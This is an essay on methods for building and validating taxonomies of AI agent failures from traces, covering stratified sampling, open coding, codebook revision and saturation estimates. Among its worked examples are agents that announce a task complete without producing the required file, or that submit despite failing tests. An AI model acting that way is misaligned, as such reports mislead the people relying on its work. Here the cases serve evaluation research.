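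Strata that predict the label well can improve the estimate of the total more than the strata in the invented pool do. On three sets of human preferences between model answers, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without strata based on the judge's scores. When they shuffled the scores, the advantage disappeared. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that up to 12.9% fewer human reviews are needed when a model's scores track human ones closely in one stratum and poorly in another. Both results depend on having a relevant score for every item. Before a codebook exists, no judge can score traces on its categories, so the team can only use strata such as task type.

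### What proportional and small samples leave out

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used proportional allocation for ErrorAtlas, their taxonomy of model errors. They sampled about 10% of the failures from each model-dataset pair, roughly 7,000 in all. Apart from small rounding effects, every failure had the same chance of selection, so the sample needs no weights. But its totals mostly describe the models that fail most. A model with 500 wrong answers on a dataset contributes 50 failures, and one with 50 contributes 5. The totals are right for describing a typical failure in the pool. To describe how a typical model fails, the team should calculate the percentages for each model first and then average them.

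Some stratified samples are too small for estimates of either kind. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts label a stratified sample of 50 traces from the 800 produced when eight agents each attempted the same 100 research tasks. The sample averages about six traces per agent and omits at least half the tasks. The researchers used it to test whether people and an automatic judge applied the taxonomy consistently, which is less demanding than estimating how common each of its 45 failure patterns is.

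If 5,000 failures come from repeated attempts at 300 tasks, the standard errors from the formulas above still describe the uncertainty about those 5,000 failures, but not about new tasks. The uncertainty about new tasks will be larger if attempts at the same task tend to fail in the same way.

### Choosing traces on purpose

In purposive sampling, people choose traces for what they expect to learn. Glaser and Strauss's theoretical sampling is one form. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review*, list several others for products already in use. A team can group similar traces and read some from each cluster, read traces with extreme values such as very slow runs, use a model to flag likely failures, or start from negative user feedback.

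These methods are good at finding failures. *How many examples do I need for an eval* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) suggests starting with 100 traces that cover different users and workflows. A person writes notes on at least the first 30, then a coding agent searches the rest for similar examples, and the person accepts or rejects each one. The person starts without the agent because its early suggestions could narrow what they notice.

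*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends also sampling apparent successes in which the agent skipped verification or succeeded only after an unexplained retry. These runs may reveal a weakness that the tests missed, but they cannot be counted when estimating how common a problem is among failures.

Some experimental evidence on the trade-off comes from outside AI evaluation. Vaaras, Airaksinen and Räsänen (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive 2D Visualization as a Sample Selection Strategy*, had twelve annotators label recordings of infant movement and of emotion in speech. The study compared three ways of choosing items: at random, with an algorithm that always picks the item least like those already chosen, and by having annotators explore a map of the data on screen. For infant movement, exploring the map captured rare classes best, but the mix of labels varied most from one annotator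 to another. Random selection was the safest method when the number or expertise of the annotators was uncertain. The researchers judged the methods mainly by how well the labelled data trained a classifier, so the result bears only indirectly on counting failures.

Counts from purposive samples mislead because the chance of selection depends on the kind of failure. Complaints are the clearest example. Suppose the 200 customer-service failures came from real customers. Sixty are unchecked refunds, 40 are valid requests that the agent refused, and 100 are other failures. Customers complain about 50% of the refusals, 20% of the other failures and 5% of the unchecked refunds, since few people object to receiving money.

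| Failure | Cases | Share of failures | Complaints | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked refund | 60 | 30% | 3 | 7% |
| Valid request refused | 40 | 20% | 20 | 47% |
| Other | 100 | 50% | 20 | 47% |

A team that reads only complaints will conclude that the agent is too strict, even though its most common single fault is being too lenient. In general, a category with prevalence *p*ₖ and complaint rate *r*ₖ makes up *p*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ of the complaints. Collecting more complaints doesn't change that share. Dividing each category's complaint count by its complaint rate would correct the bias, but to learn those rates the team would have to label failures that nobody complained about. Complaints can still be a good guide to what annoys customers.

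Searching for likely matches has a similar effect. If a search for refunds returns 40 traces and 30 of them are unchecked refunds, 75% is the rate among the search results, not in the whole pool. A classifier is more likely to flag the kinds of failure it can already recognise, so a category it misses will look rare even if it is common.

Clusters are a partial exception, because a team can use them as strata, provided it knows the size of each cluster, samples at random within each one and weights the results. If the team instead reads the most typical trace from each of 20 clusters, a cluster of 10 failures counts as much as a cluster of 1,000.

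Researchers sometimes have good reasons to sample narrowly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It sampled failed runs only from 21 tasks with mixed results, where the researchers considered a failure informative. They took at most three runs from each task and dropped some that they could not replay, which left 47. The sample suits their purpose of finding the step where a run went wrong. However, it excludes the 28 tasks that the agent never solved, which account for 224 of its roughly 380 failures, so the proportions of different errors among the 47 may differ greatly from those among all the failures.

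### Keeping a random sample for the counts

The remedy is to calculate prevalence only from a separate random sample, stratified or not. Annotators can use any traces to discover categories and improve the codebook. Once the definitions are final, they use them to label the random sample and then weight the results. Husain and Shankar also advise including some random traces in every batch, so that the team could notice failures its searches and filters do not cover. Even so, a random sample of practical size can miss a rare category.

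Putting the whole pool in random order at the start helps a team extend the sample later. *PrefixGuard* ordered runs by a fixed hash of their identifiers, which is unrelated to their contents. It first reviewed 25 runs per benchmark, then continued down the same list to 125, keeping the earlier labels. The order also prevents a reader from quietly skipping a long or tedious trace. For each trace, the team should record its stratum, the size of that stratum and the number of traces drawn from it, because nobody can reconstruct the weights without them.

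The final estimate can include the purposive readings. Suppose a search flags 50 traces in the pool, and annotators read all 50 and confirm 30 unchecked refunds. The team can treat those 50 as a fully read stratum and draw 150 traces at random from the other 4,950. If it finds one more unchecked refund there, that case represents 33, and the estimate for the pool is 63, or 1.3%, compared with a true figure of 60. This works only if the team fixes the list of 50 before the random draw and labels every trace on it, including those that turn out not to be unchecked refunds.

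Some traces in the random sample will be impossible to label. In *PrefixGuard*, reviewers could not assess 87 of the 125 failures from SkillsBench because the record held too little evidence. They found repeated unsuccessful repairs in 7 runs, which is 6% of the runs drawn but 18% of the 38 they could assess. Replacing each trace that can't be labelled with the next one that can would hide how many lack evidence, and the sample would then represent only failures that leave a clear record. It is better to report how many traces nobody could label and to give the prevalence as a percentage of all traces drawn and of those labelled.

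## Turning free-text notes into categories

In open coding, a useful note records something visible in the trace and the step where it happened. A second reader can check "edits the date parser at step 38 and submits at step 41 without running the tests" against the trace, but not "the agent was careless". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends taking notes on the whole run, from the opening request to the final state, and warns against starting with ready-made headings such as planning, retrieval and tool use.

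### From eight notes to three categories

The table shows one note from each of eight traces in the invented pool. The annotator notes every error, so these traces may have other notes.

| Note | Stratum | What the annotator wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | Edits the date parser at step 38 and submits at step 41 without running the tests |
| 2 | Web research | At step 5, copies the 2024 revenue from an article that also gives the 2025 figure |
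| 3 | Customer service | Refunds an order at step 4 without opening the refund policy |
| 4 | Coding | The log at step 12 reports an error in the date parser, but the agent edits the currency parser |
| 5 | Web research | Submits a population figure at step 11 without the required confirmation from a second source |
| 6 | Coding | Runs the same install command 16 times (steps 22 to 37) and gets the same error each time |
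| 7 | Customer service | The order record at step 3 shows "delivered", but the agent tells the customer it is in transit |
| 8 | Web research | Opens the same dead link nine times (steps 5 to 13) |

The annotator compares each new note with the earlier ones, as Glaser advised. Note 2 has little in common with note 1, but note 3 resembles note 1. One agent submitted code without running the tests, and the other paid out money without reading the policy. Note 4 resembles note 2 because both agents had the correct information in front of them and used something else. By note 8 there are three groups.

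| Category | Notes | First definition |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check | 1, 3, 5 | The agent submits a result or takes an action that no required check has confirmed |
| Misread source | 2, 4, 7 | The agent relies on a reading that contradicts a source it has opened |
| Repeated failed action | 6, 8 | The agent repeats an action at least three times with the same input and the same error |

Grouping the notes by coding, web research and customer service, though easier, would only have reproduced the strata, which the team knew before anyone read a trace. A useful test, from the instructions Lu and colleagues wrote for their software, is that a category should be specific enough to differ from the others and abstract enough to apply to more than one trace. In their example, the codes "orients by scanning", "orients by repository anatomy" and "maps workspace before acting" all become instances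 of "initial spatial orientation".

Several groupings can pass that test, so the choice also depends on how the team will use the categories. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests about five to ten themes, which should separate failures that call for different measurements or investigations. The three categories above do this. A short program can find repeated actions in the logs, but someone has to compare the source with the agent's answer to find a misreading. *Error analysis to find failure modes* adds that each category should be a yes-or-no question, because the points on a 1-to-5 scale are harder to define.

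A good name can hide a weak definition. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which audits codebooks used by language models, replaces every category name with a code such as L001 and keeps the definitions unchanged. If the labels get worse, the model was probably relying on the names. The same test would work on people. An annotator who saw only the first definition in the table, without the name "skipped check", might reasonably apply it to an agent that did the check and got a bad result.

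### A ninth note forces a split

The ninth note is such a case. In a coding trace, the agent runs the tests at step 30, writes that two still fail, and submits at step 31. The trace fits the definition of a skipped check because no required check has confirmed the result. But software that forced the agent to run the tests would not have helped, because the agent had already run them. The team therefore splits the category into "check not made" and "failed check ignored".

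The annotator now has to relabel notes 1, 3 and 5, but the notes alone are not enough because nobody had this distinction in mind when writing them. Traces 1 and 3 contain no check. In trace 5, the agent opened a second source at step 9, saw that it gave a different figure, and submitted the first figure anyway. The note for trace 5 was accurate but left this out.

| Category after the split | Notes |
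|---|---|
| Check not made | 1, 3 |
| Failed check ignored | 5, 9 |
| Misread source | 2, 4, 7 |
| Repeated failed action | 6, 8 |

Only three of the eight earlier traces needed rechecking, because the other two definitions did not change. In a larger sample, a program could do some of the rechecking. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes relabelling automatically wherever a program can compute the new label, and sending people only the ambiguous cases. Here, a program could list the coding traces with no test run after the last edit, but a person would still have to judge whether two web sources disagree.

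Teams need some rule for when to split or merge categories, or the categories will multiply. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, which separated "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure". It merged categories that described the same breakdown from different positions. For example, it put incidents in which users could not tell what an agent could access into "boundary violation".

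*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which categorises students' prompts, has stricter rules. The researchers added a subcategory only if a prompt did not fit and at least two more in the same batch had the same problem. They merged two subcategories if the prompts in them did not differ in any way the analysis would use. When a definition covered a case it was not written for, they usually added an exclusion and kept the rest of the wording. By their threshold, notes 5 and 9 would need a third similar case to get a category of their own. The threshold prevents categories with a single member, but a team looking for rare and serious failures may want to keep such categories.

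### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) followed the same steps on a much larger scale to build MAST, their taxonomy of multi-agent failures. They studied systems including ChatDev, in which agents take the roles of people in a software company, such as the chief executive.

"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" analysed 150 traces of programming and mathematics tasks from five multi-agent frameworks (ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld and AG2), chosen to cover different goals and ways of interacting. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. Six experts read them and labelled the failures without a preset list of categories, a method called open coding. They compared these labels across systems and kept memos, continuing until further traces added no new failures. Each expert spent more than 20 hours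 on this, for a total of over 120 hours. The work produced a draft list of failure modes with definitions.

The draft then went through three rounds of testing. In each round, three annotators separately labelled the same five traces, drawn at random from the original collection. They then met to settle disagreements, and before the next round they revised the taxonomy by adjusting definitions and adding, removing or merging modes. These discussions took about ten hours in addition to the labelling, or 40 minutes per trace. By the end, agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88), and the taxonomy had 14 modes in three groups.

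| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying an assigned role; repeating steps; losing context; not recognising that the task is complete |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation unexpectedly; acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
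| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Several of the modes look alike. When an agent acts without information it needed, another agent may have withheld that information, or the agent may have ignored it or lost it from its context. MAST has a category for each of these causes. In one trace, an agent that operates a phone has information on the required username format but does not pass it to the supervising agent, which then fails to log in several times. Cemri and colleagues label this as withheld information. The supervisor also did not ask for the format, so the category for acting on a wrong assumption seems to fit as well.

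The modes mostly describe behaviour, but the groups are named after causes. For example, "repeating steps" counts as a system design issue, although an agent may repeat itself because its model is weak. Cemri and colleagues accept that the model's limitations can contribute to failures in this group, but argue that better design could prevent many of them. Without changing the model, they improved ChatDev's success rate by 9.4% with clearer roles and by 15.6% with a check of the task's overall objective. These results show that design matters in ChatDev, but not that it caused each failure in the group, so group totals are harder to interpret than mode totals.

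The three rounds also tested the definitions of common failure modes better than those of rare ones. When a model later labelled 1,642 traces with the taxonomy, withheld information made up less than 1% of the failures, so the 15 traces used in the rounds may well have contained no case to test its definition on. Those traces also came from the collection the experts had used to build the list. The researchers later applied the finished taxonomy, unchanged, to two other systems, which is a better test.

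### Criteria drift

The annotators of MAST were still rewriting definitions after the experts had spent more than 120 hours reading. This is normal, because people revise their standards as they apply them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this criteria drift. In that study, nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's output. The model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets, and the participants marked its outputs as good or bad.

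Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to work out their criteria by grading.

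An annotator's standard can drift without the labels showing it. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. An annotator who does this produces consistent labels that reflect a standard he or she no longer holds.

The study was small, with one short task and sessions of about an hour, but other work supports its finding. Ten years earlier, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) had described the same problem as "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave only 82% of the pages the same label both times. The researchers proposed letting people sort items into smaller groups within a label, so that they could move a whole group if they changed their minds. More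 recently, domain experts in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) compared a chatbot's answers with scores from an automatic judge. Where they disagreed with the judge, they tried to clarify the wording of the criteria, refine the scales and add guidance on context.

A person's labels can also change without their standard improving. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings changed much more. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, and only a change of more than about 4.4 points in one person's rating could be confidently distinguished from noise.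 The data fit inconsistent rating at least as well as they fit the drift described in the title.

Annotators' standards can also get worse over time. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators rated a model's answers over three rounds. They merged several criteria into a few broad impressions and tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. A team can guard against this by asking annotators to give a reason whenever they change a label. The change may be noise unless the annotator can state a rule that would also apply to other traces, in which case the rule belongs in the codebook.

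Criteria drift is the main reason to build a codebook in several passes. A codebook written before anyone has read the traces will lack some categories and set the wrong boundaries for others, and annotators will either apply rules they disagree with or stop applying them without saying so. *Error analysis to find failure modes* recommends welcoming the drift as a sign that the team understands its data better.

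Counts made before and after a definition is revised are no longer comparable. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, using three language models as annotators. One test compared the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of a protest with the revised version it had adopted by 2024. On the same texts, the newer definition lowered the share that the models labelled as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points. Rewording alone could not explain the general pattern, because across six concepts, switching between competing definitions changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as paraphrasing a definition did. Human annotators may respond differently, but a team that saw a failure category fall by 8.5 points after a software update would probably credit the update, even if a revised definition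 had caused the fall.

### What makes a definition usable

The one-line definitions in the worked example are enough for the person who wrote them. Other annotators need to know where to look, what counts as proof and what to do when two categories seem to fit. The definitions that Shi and colleagues wrote for failures on hard agent tasks provide all of this. "Silent Deliverable" covers a task that asked for something concrete in a specific place, such as a saved file, when nothing in the trace shows that the agent produced it. Its full definition has these parts:

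- **Order of priority.** The annotator first reads the agent's final message. If it describes a next step that the agent never took, and the trace stops there, the case belongs to a different category, "Plan Over Implementation".
- **Required evidence.** Either the test output reports that the file is missing or empty, or the trace contains no tool call that would have written it and the agent treated the task as finished.
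- **Decision steps.** The annotator identifies the required file and its location, then looks in the test output for a complaint that it is missing. If there is one, the category applies. If not, the annotator searches every tool call for signs of the file.
- **Exclusions.** The category does not apply if the agent produced the file even partly or wrongly, admitted that the work was incomplete, asked for help, or timed out or crashed before it could produce anything.

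Suppose an agent in the coding stratum has to save its results in a file, and the test reports that the file is missing. The table shows how the definition applies to four ways the trace might end.

| How the trace ends | Category |
|---|---|
| The agent announces that the task is complete, but it never wrote a file | Silent Deliverable |
| The agent writes "Now I'll create the file", and the trace stops | Plan Over Implementation |
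| The agent admits that it did not manage to create the file | Neither |
| The agent saved the file in the wrong folder and announces that the task is complete | Unclear |

The test gives the same result for the first two endings, and the order of priority separates them. Neither category covers the third, because both definitions exclude agents that admit the work is incomplete. For the fourth, the decision steps and the exclusions conflict. An annotator who follows the steps will stop at the problem reported by the test and apply the category, but the exclusions rule it out because the agent did produce the file. Shi and colleagues had drafted a separate category for output in the wrong location, but left it out of their main results because one of their two panels of annotators never used it. Trying a definition on invented endings like these takes a few minutes and can reveal such problems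 before annotators label real traces.

Definitions can also state what annotators should do in doubtful cases. In one codebook, annotators who are unsure about "Silent Deliverable" should apply it if one of the strong signs is present. To apply "Algorithmic Bug", they must quote the faulty line of code or a test result that pinpoints the error; a failed run is not enough evidence of a bug. If two categories are equally common but only one has a strict standard of proof, the strict one will look rarer in the counts.

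### Categories that overlap

Two categories can each have a clear definition and still overlap. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, criticise two categories in TRAIL, the error dataset by Deshpande and colleagues. "Goal Deviation" means that "the system deviated from the task or the subtask", and "Instruction Non-compliance" means that it "failed to perform the task provided and instead did something else". The taxonomy puts the first under planning and coordination errors and the second under reasoning errors, but an agent that does the wrong task fits both.

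In one trace, the agent skipped a search it had planned and answered from its own knowledge. This step has two labels, with nearly the same explanation for each, so one mistake adds to the totals for both planning and reasoning. Its impact is rated high under one label and medium under the other. Another annotator who chose only one of the labels would have shifted the balance between the two groups, even though the agent's behaviour was the same.

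Madvil and colleagues found a similar problem with the location of errors. An agent called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments at four steps in a row. The annotations place the error in the tool call at two of the steps and in the model's message at the other two. A one-sentence rule in the codebook, such as "mark the message in which the model wrote the arguments", would have prevented this.

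They support these criticisms with individual examples and don't measure how often the problems occur. They also had a stake in the criticisms, because they were testing their own evaluation system on TRAIL and had to translate that system's findings into these categories. But the definitions clearly overlap. Under the merging rule in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, the two categories should be merged unless the analysis needs to distinguish them, in which case the definitions have to state the difference. "Goal Deviation" could cover agents that pursue a different result from the one requested, and "Instruction Non-compliance" could cover agents that pursue the right result but break an explicit rule on the way. The agent that skipped its search would then get only the second label, provided the instructions required the search.

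### One expert or a panel

Husain and Shankar prefer a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". The strongest reason for giving one person the final say is that some disagreements have no correct answer. In the EvalGen study, all the participants had a rule against hashtags in the output, but they interpreted it differently. Given the hashtag #Nike, one wanted the model to ignore the company altogether, and another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. More reading would not settle this, so someone responsible for the product has to choose. A single expert is also much faster because they can skip the discussion between annotators, which took 40 minutes per trace for MAST.

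A drawback of relying on a single expert is that nobody notices when their labels are inconsistent. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), which examines how texts frame demographic groups, had its only annotator rate some items twice without knowing which ones were repeated. The second rating matched the first exactly in 54.2% of cases and came within one point in 86.1%. Yes-or-no labels would probably be more consistent than ratings on a scale, but an expert can't check this without labelling some items twice. One person can also overlook a whole kind of failure, as happened with the early taxonomy in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

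A panel makes such problems visible, and is necessary when the work is too large for one person. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, categorised 705 failures that people had reported while running or fine-tuning open models on their own machines. Two annotators separately coded a random 20% of the reports, then grouped their codes together. The team wrote a guide with definitions and borderline examples for 60 categories, 33 for symptoms and 27 for causes. Six people practised on 50 reports and discussed their differences. Without the guide and the practice round, they would probably not have applied the categories in the same way. Two of them then labelled each report separately, and a senior author decided the remaining conflicts.

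*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in code that passes its tests, used an arrangement in between. The first author organised the codes into categories and refined them, and all the authors discussed which ones to merge, split or drop. This keeps most of the speed of a single expert and lets others object.

A team repairing its own product is usually better off with one expert annotator, since the categories only have to be useful to that team. The expert should still relabel some traces without looking at the earlier labels. Researchers who compare systems or publish their categories need at least two annotators, because their readers will have only the codebook. The codebook's author cannot test whether it is sufficient on its own, because they already know what it is supposed to mean.

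### Freezing and versioning the codebook

The team has to stop revising the codebook before labelling its random sample, because otherwise the categories would be defined differently for the first hundred traces and the second hundred. After that, annotators label cases that don't fit as "other" and write down why, and the team considers those reasons for the next version. The annotators for *AgentRx* labelled one set of traces only after the codebook was frozen. This tests the codebook more fairly than relabelling old traces, because nobody had adjusted its wording to suit the new ones.

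*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes a standard way to record the output of AI systems in institutions, describes a simple method for changing the categories later. Each version of the categories has a number, and each record includes the number of the version that applied. When a category splits, the new categories list the old one as their parent, so analysts can still count old and new records together.

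Before the split, 14.8% of the failures in the invented pool contained a skipped check. Suppose that afterwards 10.8% contain a check the agent did not make, 5.0% contain a failed check that it ignored, and 1.0% contain both. The figure comparable to the original 14.8% is the share of failures with at least one of the two problems, which is still 14.8%. Comparing the original figure with 10.8% would wrongly suggest an improvement, and adding the two new figures would give 15.8%, because failures with both problems would be counted twice.

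A parent category doesn't help when a revision moves the boundary between two existing categories, because some cases go one way and some the other. The team has to label the same traces under both versions. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study of an automated software operation run by one person, did this after revising its codebook to resolve conflicts between labels. Of 86 labels, 20 changed, including seven that had not been in dispute. For example, one incident no longer counted as fixed, because rerunning a job counts only as containing a problem under the new rules. The revision removed the intended conflicts but created new difficulties over what counts as a fix.

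*When F1 Is Not Enough* recommends revising one definition at a time, which makes it possible to see which revision changed which labels. Relabelling the same traces cannot show that the new definition is more reliable, because the people who wrote it had already seen where annotators disagreed on those traces. *Beyond the Agent Harness* notes that testing reliability requires annotators to apply the definition to cases that were not used in the revision.

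## When to stop reading, and how to test coverage

Before a team can freeze its codebook, it has to decide that it has read enough traces. The usual criterion is saturation, which researchers define in different ways. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes four meanings, two of which matter here. In Glaser and Strauss's original sense, a category is saturated when new material adds nothing to it, even after a deliberate search for varied cases. Many later researchers stop when no new categories appear. That tends to happen sooner, so a team can have a complete list of categories whose definitions still need work.

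A lack of new categories in recent traces is also weak evidence that the list is complete. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a claim of saturation is a prediction about unexamined material, which only further reading can test. Suppose a team stops after 20 random traces in a row without a new category. If 5% of failures belonged to categories it had not yet seen, there would still be a 36% chance of finding none of them in 20 traces.

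Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a more explicit rule. The analyst counts the codes in an initial set of interviews and stops when a later batch adds few new ones, commonly 5% of the initial number or less. This makes the decision easier to report but not necessarily safer. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* used the method in a study of Australian aged care homes, where new codes fell from 22 in the first family carer's interview to none by the fifth. A theme that one carer in five would raise still has a 33% chance of never coming up in five interviews.

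Sparse notes can also cause early saturation. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (2018), Weller, Vickers and colleagues analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed things like kinds of fruit or what mothers do. New items ran out sooner when people said less. Ten interviews captured 95% of the most prominent items when people listed everything they could think of, but only 53% when the researchers counted three answers per person. Similarly, an annotator who notes one error per trace may run out of new categories sooner than one who notes every error.

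### The chance of finding a rare category

If a category has prevalence *p*, a random trace misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random traces all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Prevalence | Chance of at least one case in 30 traces | Chance in 100 traces | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | 29 |
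| 5% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 14% | 39% | 598 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the prevalence, and it applies to one category at a time. If the pool contains ten categories with a prevalence of 2% each, a sample of 100 traces has about a 24% chance of including all ten. One case is also seldom enough to write a definition from, and the same sample has a 32% chance of including three or more cases of any one of these categories.

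Husain and Shankar's rule from September 2026 is to read 30 traces unaided and at least 100 in total, continuing while new traces are still informative. Thirty random traces will almost certainly reveal any failure category that makes up a tenth of the pool, which is enough to choose a first repair, but they are more likely than not to miss one that makes up 2%.

The 87% chance at 100 traces holds only if all 100 are random, but under this rule a coding agent picks later traces for their similarity to the first 30. Those will mostly add cases to known categories, so a run of them with no new category is even weaker evidence of saturation than the same run among random traces. But the varied initial pool that Husain and Shankar recommend can help find failures concentrated in a small group of traces. Ten random customer-service traces from the invented pool have a 97% chance of including an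 unchecked refund, compared with about 70% for 100 random traces from the whole pool.

### Estimating what is still missing

The formula requires a category's prevalence, which we don't know for categories we haven't seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, doesn't require the prevalence. If *f*₁ categories appear exactly once in *n* traces, about *f*₁/*n* of future failures will fall in unseen categories.

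To see why, suppose you had read every trace in the sample except one. That trace would show you a new category if none of the others shared its category, which is true of exactly *f*₁ of the *n* traces.

Suppose annotators read 100 random traces from the invented pool and find 12 categories, of which four appear once and two appear twice. The estimated share of failures in categories they haven't seen is 4/100, or 4%, which is about 200 of the 5,000 failures. Reading another 25 traces should reveal about one new category. At 20 minutes a trace, that would take more than eight hours, and the team can decide whether the new category is worth the time.

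The estimate is rough at this sample size. With *f*₂ as the number of categories seen twice, its standard error is approximately

√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁/*n*) + 2*f*₂) / *n*

which is 2.8 percentage points here, so the unseen share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. A guarantee that assumes nothing about how common the categories are is much weaker. The one given in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) places the true share within 52 points of the estimate for 100 traces, at 95% confidence, and within 16 points for 1,000.

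Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many categories are missing. If all the rare categories were equally common, the expected number never seen would be *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), which is 4 in this example. That version is unreliable with small counts and fails when *f*₂ is zero. The bias-corrected form is

*f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1))

which gives (4 × 3)/(2 × 3), or 2 missing categories, for a total of 14. When rare categories differ in prevalence, the true number tends to be higher. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing methods to machine learning systems, accordingly describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound. Two missing categories that shared 4% of the failures would have a prevalence of about 2% each. If there are more, they are rarer.

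Both estimates assume random sampling. If an agent searches for similar examples, categories seen once will become categories seen several times, and the list will look more complete than it is. In a stratified sample, each category seen once should add *W*ₕ/*n*ₕ to the estimated unseen share instead of 1/*n*, where *h* is the stratum it came from.

They also assume one label per trace. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) examined how twelve models fail on a benchmark in eleven languages, and found more than one category in 50.1% of failures. A team can either use only the primary label of each trace or use Chao2, a related formula that counts the traces in which each category occurs. With several labels per trace, *f*₁/*n* estimates the average number of unseen categories in the next trace, which can exceed the share of traces that contain any.

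Finally, the definitions have to be stable. If the team splits a category seen twice into two categories seen once each, *f*₁ rises to 6 and *f*₂ falls to 1. The estimated unseen share then rises from 4% to 6%, and the estimated number of missing categories from 2 to 7.5, without anyone reading another trace. Merging rare categories into "other" lowers the estimates, so before tidying the list the team should record how many categories appeared only once.

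### Checking the estimate repeatedly

A team that recalculates *f*₁/*n* after every trace and stops when the figure looks good will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper bound that remains valid however often the team checks it.

The method works like a series of bets that the unseen share is below a limit *u*, starting with a stake of 1. In the simplest version, each trace with no new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1 + *u*, and each trace with a new kind multiplies it by *u*. If the unseen share is *u* or more, the bets at best break even on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence that the unseen share is below *u*.

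With *u* at 10%, this takes 32 quiet traces from the start, compared with 29 for a team that fixed the number in advance. But finding one new category cuts the stake by 90%, and the bettor can't simply start again after each discovery. The full method therefore spreads the initial stake over bets of different sizes and starting points.

Li and colleagues tested the method on SWE-Chat, a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, after a model and a clustering program had sorted the failures into 538 categories. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than 10% of future sessions would contain an unseen kind of failure. Only about 15% of sessions contained any failure, so up to two thirds of failures could still have been of unseen kinds. They needed so many sessions largely because the categories were so narrow, and a codebook with a dozen categories should need far fewer.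 The bound also treats all failures as equally serious, so a team worried about a rare but disastrous failure has to look for it deliberately.

### Testing a finished taxonomy

These estimates apply only to the pool that the sample came from. A team can test whether a taxonomy works elsewhere by freezing it and labelling failures from other systems or tasks. *AgentRx* did this with 45 traces from nine other task domains, and its published percentages account for 44 of them. Even if 45 randomly chosen traces all fit a taxonomy, about 6% of failures could still fit no category. Cemri and colleagues found high agreement when annotators applied MAST unchanged to two new systems, but annotators can agree on a label that fits badly. The researchers do not claim that MAST is exhaustive.

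Another test is to rebuild the taxonomy with different settings. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did this with ErrorAtlas, mainly the less frequent categories changed. The common categories therefore look stable, but the list of rare ones depends partly on the settings.

The share of failures that annotators label "other" can be used to track coverage over time. If they use the label for 3 of 100 random traces, about 3% of failures in the pool lie outside the taxonomy, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 8.5%. A rise after a software update may point to new kinds of failure. A low share is harder to interpret, because annotators may stretch a category to avoid using "other". They can't do that if they describe the failures before seeing the categories.

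### A test with blind descriptions and correct runs

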